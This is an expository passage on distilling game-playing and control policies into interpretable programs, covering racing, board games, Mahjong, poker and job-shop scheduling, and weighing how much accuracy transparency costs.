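If a network clearly beats the template on held-out games with the same inputs, the template is missing something, even if the network is far from perfect. A tie doesn't show that the template is complete, because both may be missing the same thing.

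The four-in-a-row networks probably came fairly close to predicting moves as well as possible. The largest had millions of games to learn from, and slightly smaller ones did almost as well on the same moves. But this plateau shows only that adding more layers and units of the same kind didn't help. The researchers also tried convolutional networks, which look for local patterns on the board, but these predicted moves less well.

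For an individual player, the network may be useless as a benchmark. In the laboratory study of four-in-a-row, each person made about 137 moves, far too few to train a large network from scratch. The template might well predict better than such a network, which would put completeness above 100%. The Botzone program's roughly 50,000 games are a much better basis, but no one has published a check of whether more games or a larger network would change the 75.31%.

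One such check would train the network to imitate a teacher for which the highest achievable agreement is known. The fitted Mahjong template could be that teacher, playing thousands of games and choosing each move at random according to its own probabilities. The highest achievable agreement would then be the average probability of its most likely move. If the network fell far short of this, it would need more data or a different design. A small shortfall would be encouraging, though the real teacher may be harder to learn than the template.

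## Letting the program's structure be learned too

Researchers improved the four-in-a-row template by finding positions where its output differed from a neural network's, then writing each missing part by hand. A computer can also search for the missing parts, changing the program's formulas and conditions as well as its numbers. This search may find rules that the designer never thought of, but there are so many possible programs that it needs strong guidance about which ones to try.

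### A sketch instead of a template

In *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, Verma, Murali and colleagues (2018) searched for programs that drive a car in the racing simulator TORCS. They used a neural network trained by reinforcement learning as the teacher. The programs are written in a small language with numbers, arithmetic, if-then-else conditions, and operations that pick out one past sensor reading or combine the last few.

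Most programs in this language can't drive at all, so Verma and colleagues also wrote a sketch, a set of rules that limits which programs the search may consider. Their sketch allows only PID controllers, a standard tool in engineering, and conditions for switching between them. A PID controller is designed to keep a sensor reading at a target. It calculates its output from the latest difference between the target and the reading, the sum of recent differences, and the latest change in the reading. The search determines how many controllers to use, which sensors they read, when to switch between them, and the value of every number. The sketch therefore covers an unlimited number of templates like the Mahjong one, which is a single program with open parameters.

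The search works as follows:

1. The network drives a lap, and the computer records the sensor readings and the network's actions.
2. The computer generates several programs that imitate those actions closely, lets each one drive, and keeps the one with the highest reward. The reward depends on the car's speed, angle and position on the track.
3. The current program drives a lap. The network supplies the action it would have taken for each set of readings, and the computer adds these to the record, much as in DAgger.
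4. The computer creates edited versions of the program. It turns the numbers back into open parameters, deletes some parts, and fills the gaps with other parts that the sketch allows, trying shorter versions first.
5. It fits the parameters of each version and keeps the version whose actions are closest to the network's.
6. The new program drives a lap. If its reward is higher than before, the search returns to step 3. Otherwise, it stops and outputs the previous program.

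Verma and colleagues use Bayesian optimisation for step 5. It uses the settings already tried to build a statistical model of how the distance from the teacher depends on the parameters, then uses that model to choose the next setting. It doesn't need slopes, so it also works for the thresholds in the conditions.

The teacher makes the search easier because it gives a correct answer for every set of readings. The reward is only measured over a whole lap, and it can change erratically after a small edit to the program. But the search still selects its final program by reward, not by how closely it copies the teacher.

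### A learned racing program

On Aalborg, the harder of the two training tracks, the search found this program for the accelerator:

```
if the car is within 0.001 of the middle of the track:   target = 0.44
otherwise:                                               target = 0.40

acceleration = 3.97  × (target − latest engine speed)
             + 0.01  × (sum of the last five differences from the target)
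             + 48.79 × (previous engine speed − latest engine speed)
```

The program uses only two of the 29 available sensors. If the engine speed has been steady at 0.42, the result is +0.08 in the middle of the track and −0.08 elsewhere. If the engine speed has just risen from 0.41 to 0.42, the last line adds −0.49, which outweighs everything else. The program therefore mainly resists sudden changes in engine speed.

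The condition probably has little effect, although it looks like driving strategy. The car's position normally lies between −1 and 1, so the car is rarely within 0.001 of the middle. When Verma and colleagues banned all conditions, the best program was about six seconds slower per lap on Aalborg and 0.04 seconds slower on the other track.

The table gives the average lap times. A dash means that twelve hours of searching produced no program that could finish the race.

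| Driver | CG-Speedway-1 | Aalborg |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network (the teacher) | 0:54.27 | 1:49.66 |
| Learned program | 1:01.56 | 2:38.87 |
| Learned program without conditions | 1:01.60 | 2:45.13 |
| Search without a teacher | 2:07.09 | – |
| Search without readings from the program's own laps | – | – |
| Search without a sketch | – | – |

The learned program was 13% slower than its teacher on the easier track and 45% slower on Aalborg. The last three rows show how much the search depends on its guidance. The search found nothing useful without the sketch, so the designer's ideas still matter a lot.

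Verma and colleagues then tested both drivers on four tracks that neither had seen, two for each training track. The programs finished all four, while the networks crashed on each one after 1.6 to 3.2 kilometres. Verma and colleagues suggest that the sketch helps because it rules out erratic policies. The programs did steer much more smoothly; on CG-Speedway-1, the standard deviation of their steering was 0.13, compared with 0.60 for the networks. But the programs also drove more slowly, and the experiment doesn't rule out that a network trained to drive as cautiously would have finished too.

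Either way, the programs did well on the new tracks because they differed from their teacher networks. A reader who took the programs as explanations of the networks would wrongly expect the networks to drive smoothly and cautiously.

### Learning structure from weak players

Verma and colleagues' method needs a good teacher that can answer queries throughout the search. The method in *What can we Learn Even From the Weakest?* (Medeiros, Aleixo and Lelis, 2022) needs only a few recorded games, which can come from a player who nearly always loses.

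Medeiros and colleagues wanted a program that could beat one particular opponent. Searching for one by playing games is slow, and at first nearly every program loses, so the results don't show which programs are closer to winning. They therefore search first for programs that imitate a recorded player. They take the imitation that does best against the opponent and start a second search from it, this time for programs that win more games. The sketch here is the structure of that imitation, and the second search can change any part of it.

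The more successful of their two search methods is simulated annealing. It starts with a random program and repeatedly replaces a random part. For example, it might change "if b₁ then c₁" to "if b₁ then c₂". It always accepts a new program that scores at least as well as the old one, and it accepts a worse one with this probability:

chance = e^(200 × change in score / temperature)

The temperature starts at 100 and falls with each step. At the start, a program that wins 10 percentage points fewer games has an 82% chance of being accepted. After 21 steps, the temperature is about 5 and the chance is 2%. The search can therefore escape a poor structure early on, and later it mostly improves the structure it has.

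Medeiros and colleagues first tested the method on Can't Stop, a dice game in which players move markers up columns. After each successful roll, a player can stop and secure the progress made in that turn or roll again and risk losing it. The programs played against a published strategy. Each learned from three games played by a human who had beaten that strategy, by the strategy against itself, or by a player that moved at random and won only 2.8% of its games against the strategy.

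Searches that began with imitation did better than those that didn't, and only annealing with imitation produced programs that beat the opponent more than half the time. The human's games were the most useful, but the random player's worked surprisingly well. A good program has to add up a score for all the unsecured markers and stop when the total is high enough. The random player stops half the time, so its games include markers becoming secure. To reproduce this, a program needs some way of deciding to stop, which the later search can improve.

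The search worked better when it measured imitation by comparing which squares the program and the player would have secured by the end of the game than when it counted matching moves. Good players usually roll again, so a program that never stops still matches most of their moves. Average agreement therefore hides the failure to stop, and it can hide rare blunders in the same way.

The other game was MicroRTS, a simplified war game in which players collect resources, build barracks and train units. The opponent was COAC, a hand-written program that won the 2020 competition. The searches that used imitation copied either COAC or one of two players that never beat it. On the two largest of the four maps, searches without imitation found no program that could beat COAC, while annealing with imitation found winning programs on every map. Some of these came from imitating a player that controlled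 individual units in more detail than the programming language could express.

Medeiros and colleagues print one winning program, which has only eleven lines. It sends four workers to collect resources, builds a barracks, trains units that attack from a distance, and keeps those units together. The units then attack the enemies closest to being destroyed. This program won every test game against COAC, but each test consisted of just two games, one from each starting position. The search had also selected it to beat COAC, so it might lose to other opponents.

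These programs take their structure from a player's games but are not faithful copies of the player. They are useful to someone who wants a strong, readable program, but they are little help in understanding the player.

### Extracting tactics and rules

Another approach is to extract separate tactics from a player instead of one complete program. *Extracting tactics learned from self-play in general games* (Soemers, Samothrakis and colleagues, 2023) did this for 43 board games. The teachers had learned by playing against themselves, and they scored each move by adding up the weights of the small patterns of pieces it matched, such as a pattern for completing a line of four. A person can read any one pattern, but a teacher can have as many as 852 of them, and many overlap.

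Soemers and colleagues therefore fitted decision trees that test only a few patterns. Each tree takes a position and one possible move as input and outputs a rating for that move. A tree that chose the best move directly would need thousands of possible outputs in a game like chess.

They tried several kinds of rating, and the choice changed which tactics the trees contained. In Hex, players try to connect opposite sides of a board. Soemers and colleagues fitted trees with a single question to the same teacher in three ways:

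- The tree that predicts the teacher's raw score asks about a pattern that it strongly discourages. Soemers and colleagues know of no strategic reason for this and suspect that it comes from weak play during training.
- The tree that sorts moves into the best quarter, the worst quarter and the middle half asks about the opponent's edges of the board. It puts nearly all moves in the middle half whatever the answer is, so its advice is of little use.
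- The tree that estimates whether a move is the best one asks whether it would block a future connection between two enemy pieces. It gives such moves a 22% chance of being the best, compared with 1% for others. This resembles a well-known tactic in Hex.

A reader who saw only one of these trees could easily mistake its question for the teacher's most important idea.

Small trees can still be useful. Soemers and colleagues used them to guide a search program in 30 of the games. With trees that check at most three conditions per move, the program won 67% of its games on average against the same search without guidance. With the teacher's full set of patterns, it won only 58%, probably because checking so many patterns left less time to search.

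Krishnan and colleagues learned their chess rules with inductive logic programming, which searches for combinations of conditions that fit a set of examples. They supplied a vocabulary of chess facts, such as "this piece attacks that square". Rules can only combine these facts, so the vocabulary limits the search much as a sketch does. The positive examples were moves that beginners made, and the negative examples were moves from other sources. The search looked for rules that suggest many of the beginners' moves and few of the others, and discarded rules that never applied or that matched too few of the beginners' moves. They leave testing whether players understand the rules or improve by using them to future work.

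The vocabulary can also be too basic. *Towards Cognitive-Plausible Explanations for Board Game Agents with Genetic Programming*, a 2025 workshop paper by Eberhardinger, Rupp and colleagues, presents a method that first evolves small programs to test a few squares of the board, for example to check whether a certain square is empty. A decision tree then uses the results to predict the teacher's move. The teachers were search programs, and the data came from recorded games.

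| | Tic-tac-toe | Connect Four |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded positions | 319 | 439 |
| Small programs evolved | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Small programs the tree needed | 21 | 379 |

For tic-tac-toe, a person can follow the tree's decisions. One path checks whether the player holds the first two squares of a column and the last is empty, and if so completes the column. For Connect Four, Eberhardinger and colleagues call the tree incomprehensible. It needed nearly one small program for every position, so it may have memorised the record instead of finding general tactics. Many of the programs checked only one or two squares, and the language had no operation for counting pieces. The search also favoured tests that succeed in many positions, including tests that compare a square with itself, which always succeed. Eberhardinger and colleagues suggest rewarding tests that cover more squares and adding operations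 closer to human ideas.

### Programs written by language models

A language model already knows a lot about programming and games, so it can propose a whole program without a hand-written sketch. Researchers run the program, show the model the results, and ask for a better version. *Learning Game-Playing Agents with Generative Code Optimization* reports that Python programs improved this way played Atari video games about as well as neural networks, with far less practice. <br>

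The Atari study (2025) used feedback from the game itself. *PolicyEvolve* (2025) instead has each new program play against a pool of earlier programs and adds it to the pool once it wins more than 60% of its games.

Hennes, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Code-Space Response Oracles*, provide better evidence because they tested their programs against outside opponents. In each of 20 rounds, the language model Gemini 2.5 Pro received information about the strongest programs so far and wrote a new one to beat them. For comparison, they also trained neural networks in the same kind of loop.

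One of the games was Leduc poker, which has six cards and two rounds of betting. Each match lasted 100 hands, so a program could learn its opponent's habits. Of the three test opponents, one always called, one always folded when it could, and one played a strategy that is nearly perfect for a single hand.

| Player | Average score | Loss against its worst opponent |
|---|---|---|
| Programs by the language model (best version) | 49.3 | 4.4 |
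| Neural networks | 13.3 | 58.4 |
| Nearly perfect single-hand strategy | 39.8 | 0.0 |

The programs scored higher than the nearly perfect strategy because they won far more from the opponent that always calls, 110.3 compared with 62.1. They won less from the one that always folds, 42.0 compared with 57.4. The best one calculates the value of a raise roughly like this:

value = chance of a fold × pot + chance of a call × expected result if called

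If the pot is 10, the opponent folds 60% of the time, and the program expects to lose 4 when the opponent calls, a raise is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 4 = 4.4. The program estimates the chance of a fold from earlier hands, so it bluffs constantly against someone who always folds and raises only with very strong hands against someone who always calls. A reader can see this in the formula. With only three test opponents, though, the average score depends heavily on the two easy ones.

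The other game was rock-paper-scissors over 1,000 rounds, against 43 programs from old competitions. The best program combines 32 ways of predicting the opponent's next move. Each prediction is weighted by the fifth power of its recent score, so doubling the score multiplies its influence by 32. This program would have placed between second and third in the competition. The neural networks are a weak comparison because they lost on average, while random moves would have roughly broken even.

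*Program Distillation* (Zheng, Ren and He, 2026) compared ten language models on 27 control tasks, including Pong and blackjack. Each model started with a simple working program and revised it using test results. The best model's programs averaged 0.728 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.204 for the starting programs and 0.656 for PPO, a standard method for training neural networks. Five of the ten models beat PPO. The lead over PPO was largest on tasks with a fixed set of actions and small on those that require continuous control. The tasks are well known, so the models' training data probably included solutions. PPO was also trained only once per task.

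Zheng and colleagues called a model's change to the code structural if it altered anything besides the numbers.

| | Structural changes | Changes to numbers only |
|---|---|---|
| Improved the program | 33.1% | 34.6% |
| Produced at least a quarter of the run's total gain | 12.8% | 2.3% |
| Median share of the total gain, when successful | 9.28% | 1.44% |

The two kinds of change succeeded about equally often, but structural changes were much more likely to produce a large gain. This supports searching for structure, at least when the starting program is poor. The search may help less when it starts from a carefully designed template, such as the Mahjong one.

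None of these language models imitated a recorded player. Zheng and colleagues call the model a teacher because it supplies the ideas, but it provides no moves to compare with the program's. The same process could produce a copy of a player if researchers scored each program by how well it predicts that player's moves. Hennes and colleagues cite a 2025 study that used a similar evolutionary search to discover models of human and animal behaviour.

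Such copies would need the same checks as the fan weights in Mahjong. Language models often add comments explaining what each part of a program is for, which Hennes and colleagues value. But a comment describes the intended purpose, and the code may do something else. Even a correct comment wouldn't show that the player thinks that way.

### What is lost when the structure can change

A fixed template gives every player the same list of parameters. With a learned structure, two players can end up with programs that have different parts, and then there may be no numbers to compare. Verma and colleagues' accelerator programs for the two training tracks show what a comparison requires. Both happen to have the same structure:

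| | Aalborg | CG-Speedway-1 |
|---|---|---|
| Target engine speed in the middle of the track | 0.44 | 0.64 |
| Target engine speed elsewhere | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Weight of the latest difference | 3.97 | 0.95 |
| Weight of the sum of recent differences | 0.01 | 5.02 |
| Weight of the latest change | 48.79 | 43.89 |

The program for the easier track has higher targets, as one might expect. The weights of the sum differ by a factor of about 500, which exaggerates the difference in behaviour. If the engine speed is steady, the sum is five times the latest difference, so the two terms have a combined weight of 4.0 on Aalborg and 26.1 on CG-Speedway-1. Even this comparison would have been difficult if one program had used a different sensor or had no condition.

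One alternative is to compare behaviour instead of parameters. Zheng and colleagues did this for 198 Pong programs, measuring how long rallies lasted and how often the paddle changed direction. Nearly all the strongest programs had long rallies and few changes of direction. Zheng and colleagues suggest that this may be the best style, but a program that rarely misses will have longer rallies whatever its style. The measurements work for any program or human player, but don't show which part of a program causes the behaviour.

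Learned programs can also become too long to read, as the Connect Four tree did. A search that optimizes only the score does not favor short programs. To keep programs short, Verma and colleagues try shorter ones first and, when lap times are within a second of each other, choose the program with fewer conditions.

A larger search also makes lucky matches more likely. Suppose that 1,000 useless rules each have a 5% chance of matching any given move. On 100 recorded moves, a typical rule matches five, but the best of the thousand will probably match 13 or more. The final program therefore needs a test on games that were not used to choose its structure.

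One compromise is to search for a structure that fits several players reasonably well, then keep it fixed and fit its numbers to each player separately. The numbers would be comparable across players again, and the structure could still include ideas that human designers had missed. But the shared structure might leave out a habit that only one player has, in which case that player's copy could not express it.

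## How much accuracy transparency costs

Li and colleagues limited their Mahjong template to 126 parameters to keep it readable. To see how much fidelity this cost, they also copied the Botzone program with two larger templates and a neural network. The first version of their paper gives these results:

| Copy | Parameters | Top-3 agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Original template | 126 | 92.75% |
| Larger template | 2,804 | 93.77% |
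| Largest template | 3,280 | 94.57% |
| Neural network | 34 million | 95.69% |

The network has about 270,000 times as many parameters as the original template, but its top-3 agreement is only 2.94 percentage points higher. The teacher's move falls outside the network's top three in 4.31% of the counted positions, compared with 7.25% for the original template, so the network still has about 40% fewer misses.

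### Where the extra parameters went

Li and colleagues don't describe the larger templates, but they do say how many parameters each group has:

| Group | Original | Larger | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fan weights | 80 | 2,720 | 2,800 |
| Availability weights | 12 | 50 | 435 |
| Tile weights | 34 | 34 | 45 |

Since 2,720 is 80 × 34, the larger template may have a separate weight for each fan with each kind of tile. These and a few other additions, 2,678 parameters in all, raised agreement by 1.02 points. The next 476 parameters, mostly availability weights, raised it by another 0.80. The original template may therefore have been weak at calculating a tile's availability.

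The journal version supports this. Li and colleagues gained 0.72 points by moving the adjustable factor from claims to draws, without adding any parameters. That is 70% of the gain from the first 2,678 extra parameters. Part of the accuracy loss that seemed to come from using a small program therefore came from using a worse formula.

Li and colleagues say that the larger templates are harder to explain, but they didn't test this with readers. Parameter count alone doesn't show whether a player can interpret the weights. If the 2,720 fan weights form a grid of fans and tiles, the single weight for Seven Pairs becomes a row of 34 numbers, and a player could still look for the highest and lowest. But even the 50 availability weights may be unreadable if the extra numbers don't correspond to anything a player knows.

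Transparency may not explain all of the remaining gap between the template and the network either. If the network also received the opponents' discards, part of the gap may come from the template lacking that information, and designers could add some of it without making the template much harder to follow.

### The decision-tree comparison

Li and colleagues also fitted a random forest to the Botzone program's moves. A random forest combines the votes of many decision trees, in this case 100. The forest's first choice matched the program's move in 28.91% of the counted positions, and its top three choices included that move in 34.82%. They conclude that decision trees are unsuitable for Mahjong, where a player meets many positions unlike those in the record.

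The second figure is suspiciously low. The forest's first choice is wrong in 71.09% of the positions. A player has at most 14 different tiles to discard, so in those positions two random guesses among the other 13 would be right at least 15% of the time and add about 11 points. The forest's second and third choices add less than 6. Perhaps the forest also ranks illegal moves, such as discarding a tile the player doesn't hold. If so, removing those moves from its ranking would improve the result without changing the trees.

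The forest's inputs are a bigger problem for the comparison. The template's search already extracts much of the relevant information from the position, but Li and colleagues don't say what the forest received. If it had only the visible tiles, it had to learn the winning patterns from questions such as "does the player hold the 6 of bamboos?" There are 21 different chows alone, and a tree needs separate questions to recognise each one. In that case, the comparison mostly measures the value of the search and is weak evidence about trees.

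A fairer test would give a tree the results of the search. For each possible discard, the inputs could include the share of the listed hands that don't need the tile, and the number of tiles missing from the nearest hand that does need it. The tree would then rate one discard at a time, as Soemers and colleagues' trees do in board games. If it still scored about 35%, the case against trees would be much stronger.

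A forest is also a poor example of a transparent method, because following one of its moves means working through 100 trees and counting their votes. A single tree is easier to follow, but its explanation may not be stable. *CDT* (2020) reports that trees fitted to imitate a policy can differ markedly between runs, both in structure and in the importance they give each input, so two readers could get different explanations of the same teacher. The paper's own trees first combine the inputs in simple formulas and then test the results. They performed better than related trees while using far fewer parameters, which again suggests that the choice of inputs matters a lot.

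### Counting parameters, lines and steps

A parameter count doesn't show how many parameters a reader needs for one move. The blackjack template has 20 parameters but uses only one for each decision. If a Mahjong position has 64 listed hands that each lack five tiles, the Mahjong template requires 320 estimates of the chance of drawing a tile. Each estimate multiplies twelve quantities by their weights, for a total of 3,840 multiplications, although many repeat.

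The Pong tree with 769 nodes is long to read but quick to carry out, the opposite of the Mahjong calculation. It contains 384 questions, but if the tree is balanced, a single move requires only about nine of them. Readers will probably prefer the Mahjong calculation for an overview of a player's style and the tree for checking individual moves by hand.

The length of a program depends on the notation. A weighted sum of twelve inputs can count as one line or as 23 multiplications and additions. *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* (2025) therefore translates different kinds of policy into a common language before comparing them. Its two measures can be computed without human readers and are proxies for simulatability, which is how easily a person can work out the policy's action from its inputs.

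A shorter program can also have harder steps. The tree programs in *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) use oblique tests, which combine several inputs. For example, "is the ball more than twice as far away as the opponent?" could replace a long series of tests on each distance, but the reader has to compare two quantities to answer it.

### Tests with human readers

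Experiments can show which kinds of complexity make explanations harder for people to use. *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?* (2018) describes experiments that varied the number of lines, terms per line, and new concepts in an explanation, and how often variables were repeated. Longer explanations made people slower and less satisfied but had little effect on their accuracy. *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (2019) reports that when people read decision sets, which are collections of if-then rules, new concepts slowed them most, followed by length, while repeated variables had little effect.

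This suggests that the 80 fan weights in the Mahjong template may be easier to understand than the 12 availability weights. An experienced player already knows the fans but would have to learn the availability factor, a new concept built from quantities such as 1 − 1/N. A beginner would have to learn both, so the program is less transparent to them. The experiments used rules rather than weighted sums, so the results may not carry over.

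They also suggest that a test of transparency should limit the reader's time. People given a harder explanation mostly took longer instead of making more mistakes, so without a time limit, a long program could appear as transparent as a short one.

Li and colleagues report no test of whether experts can predict the copy's moves. For Mahjong, researchers could run one by giving players a minute to predict each move. One group would have the program and its weights, and the other would have seen only some of the copy's games. Good players can guess many discards without help, so the difference between the groups matters more than either group's score.

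A program can also help people who can't predict exactly what it will do. Skirzyński, Becker and Lieder worked on teaching people strategies distilled into readable rules, and Saulières lists their 2021 method among the surrogates that use decision trees. The natural test of a copy meant for teaching is whether students who study it play better than students who spend the same time practising. A simpler copy might do better on this test even with lower fidelity, because students would remember more of it.

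### A program that chooses scheduling rules

*Scheduling That Speaks* (Hu, Zhang and Baier, 2026) compares readable programs with neural networks on job shop scheduling. Jobs have to pass through a set of machines, each machine can do only one operation at a time, and the aim is to finish all the jobs as early as possible. Factories often use simple rules, such as starting the job with the shortest next operation. The programs choose which of five such rules to apply at each moment. They learn from the finishing times of trial schedules, without a teacher.

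One of the programs is:

```
if 1.00 + 0.79×LD − 0.84×AM + 1.20×AO − 0.84×JD − 1.84×ST > 0:
    choose the job with the most work remaining
otherwise, if −1.11 − 0.24×LD + 1.66×AM + 1.35×AO − 1.98×JD + 1.46×ST > 0:
    choose the job with the fewest operations remaining
otherwise:
    choose the job with the shortest next operation
```

AM and AO are the shares of machines and operations that are available. LD, JD and ST measure unevenness in machine loads, remaining job times and operation lengths, respectively. If all five are 0.5, the first sum is 0.235, and the program picks the job with the most work remaining. If ST rises to 0.9, the first sum falls to −0.50 and the second is 0.60, so the program picks the job with the fewest operations remaining. A reader can see at once that uneven operation lengths make the program less likely to use the first rule, but has to do the arithmetic to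 find that the choice changes when ST reaches 0.63.

The table shows how much longer the schedules took than the best known ones, for four groups of problems. The networks in the last column build or improve schedules directly, without the five rules.

| Jobs × machines | Best single rule | Network that chooses rules | Program that chooses rules | Best direct network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 × 15 | 17.71% | 16.96% | 9.14% | 6.50% |
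| 30 × 20 | 23.44% | 20.83% | 14.87% | 12.70% |
| 50 × 15 | 15.48% | 13.95% | 5.81% | 2.70% |
| 100 × 20 | 7.74% | 7.06% | 1.02% | 1.70% |

The programs did better than the network that chose among the same rules, so transparency didn't reduce performance in that comparison. A network may be able to represent an equally good policy, but the programs were easier to find. Hu and colleagues attribute the network's weakness to its training, in which the only reward comes when the whole schedule is finished.

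The direct networks did better than the programs in three of the four groups. This suggests that restricting a program to five familiar rules makes it perform worse, but the comparison is rough because the networks' results come from other papers, which used different amounts of computing. Hu and colleagues also trained a new program for each problem, so the table doesn't show how well one program would handle problems it had never seen.

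### What greater depth can buy

Hu and colleagues also derive a limit on how much a program loses by having few conditions. The depth d is the largest number of conditions that the program checks before it chooses a rule. For the best program of a given depth:

loss ≤ K × c^d

K is a constant that depends on the problem. Each condition splits a group of situations in two, and c is the factor by which this shrinks the distance between the most different situations in a group. If c were 0.5, each extra level would halve the limit. But deeper programs are much longer. A full program of depth 4 has 15 conditions with 90 numbers, while one of depth 8 has 255 conditions with 1,530 numbers.

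With five inputs, however, c can't stay at 0.5, because a condition that splits the situations by the share of available machines leaves the other four inputs as varied as before. To halve the distances within a group, the program has to halve the range of each input, which takes about five levels and creates up to 32 groups. At depth 4, the maximum that Hu and colleagues allow, the limit has fallen by only a little over a third.

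The formula also takes the five inputs and five rules as given, so it covers the loss from having too few conditions but not the loss from a missing input or rule. Hu and colleagues capped the depth because large programs are hard for people to understand. They report no experiment that varies the depth and leave studies with human readers to future work, so the effects of depth on accuracy and on ease of understanding have not been measured.

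### Why a few terms can be enough

Ingo Althöfer, a German mathematician, proved in 1993 that a few well-chosen terms can nearly match a large linear evaluation function, the kind of weighted sum that many chess programs use. We can see why from a version of the argument that picks terms at random. Suppose the large function is:

V(x) = w₁f₁(x) + w₂f₂(x) + … + wₙfₙ(x)

Each f describes one feature of position x on a scale from 0 to 1, and each w is a positive weight. A penalty fits this form if we treat it as a bonus for not having the fault, which changes every score by the same amount. Let W be the sum of the weights. For any M positions, there is a function with at most k of the terms that differs from V by no more than εW in all of them, as long as:

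k > ln(2M) / (2ε²)

The bound does not depend on n, the number of terms in the large function. With an ε of 10%, 461 terms are enough for 5,000 positions, and 1,152 are enough for a million times as many positions.

To prove this, we pick k terms at random, allowing repeats, with each term's chance proportional to its weight, and give every pick a weight of W/k. Heavy terms come up more often, so the average over all possible draws is exactly V. By Hoeffding's inequality, the chance that a draw is off by more than εW in a particular position is at most 2e^(−2kε²). The chance that it is off by that much in at least one of the M positions is at most M times this bound. If k satisfies the condition above, the result is less than 1, so at least one draw is accurate to within εW in every position.

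The guarantee is too weak to be much practical use in chess. With 35 terms and 5,000 positions, ε is about 36%. In the chess copy that David and colleagues fitted to Falcon, the pieces of both sides have a combined weight of about 7,700 centipawns. If W is roughly that total, the guarantee allows an error of about 2,800 centipawns, or almost three queens. The copy's average error was only 30 centipawns. An average error is easier to keep small than the largest error, but the copy was still far more accurate than the guarantee requires, probably because the pieces account for most of the score and the fitted weights for the other terms were good.

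The theorem also applies only if someone has already listed the right terms, because the small function takes all its terms from the large one. It doesn't cover the value of a Mahjong hand, which involves multiplying probabilities, or a neural network that doesn't compute a weighted sum of features people can name.

### Habits that nobody has named

The results for the chess copy, the scheduling programs and the revised Mahjong formula fit Rudin's view that an interpretable model need not be less accurate. In each case, people had already found useful concepts, such as the bishop pair in chess or most work remaining in scheduling, and the program only had to combine them well.

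A readable program should lose more accuracy where good play depends on patterns that people haven't noticed or can't describe, because a designer can't write formulas for them. AlphaZero may rely on such patterns in four-in-a-row, since its network didn't seem to represent two in a row. Part of the direct scheduling networks' advantage may also come from choices that none of the five rules would make.

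Researchers added parameters for the habits they recognised in human players of that game, but these parameters closed only about a tenth of the gap between the template and a neural network. If many small habits account for the rest, each one needs its own addition to the program, which becomes harder to read as its fidelity improves.

In Mahjong, the largest template includes the teacher's move in its top three in about 18 more of every 1,000 counted positions than the original template does. Researchers could collect the positions where only the largest template succeeds and ask expert players what they have in common. If the experts recognised a few habits, designers could add a handful of named parameters and keep the program readable. If they found no pattern, the extra fidelity would probably depend on numbers that nobody can interpret.
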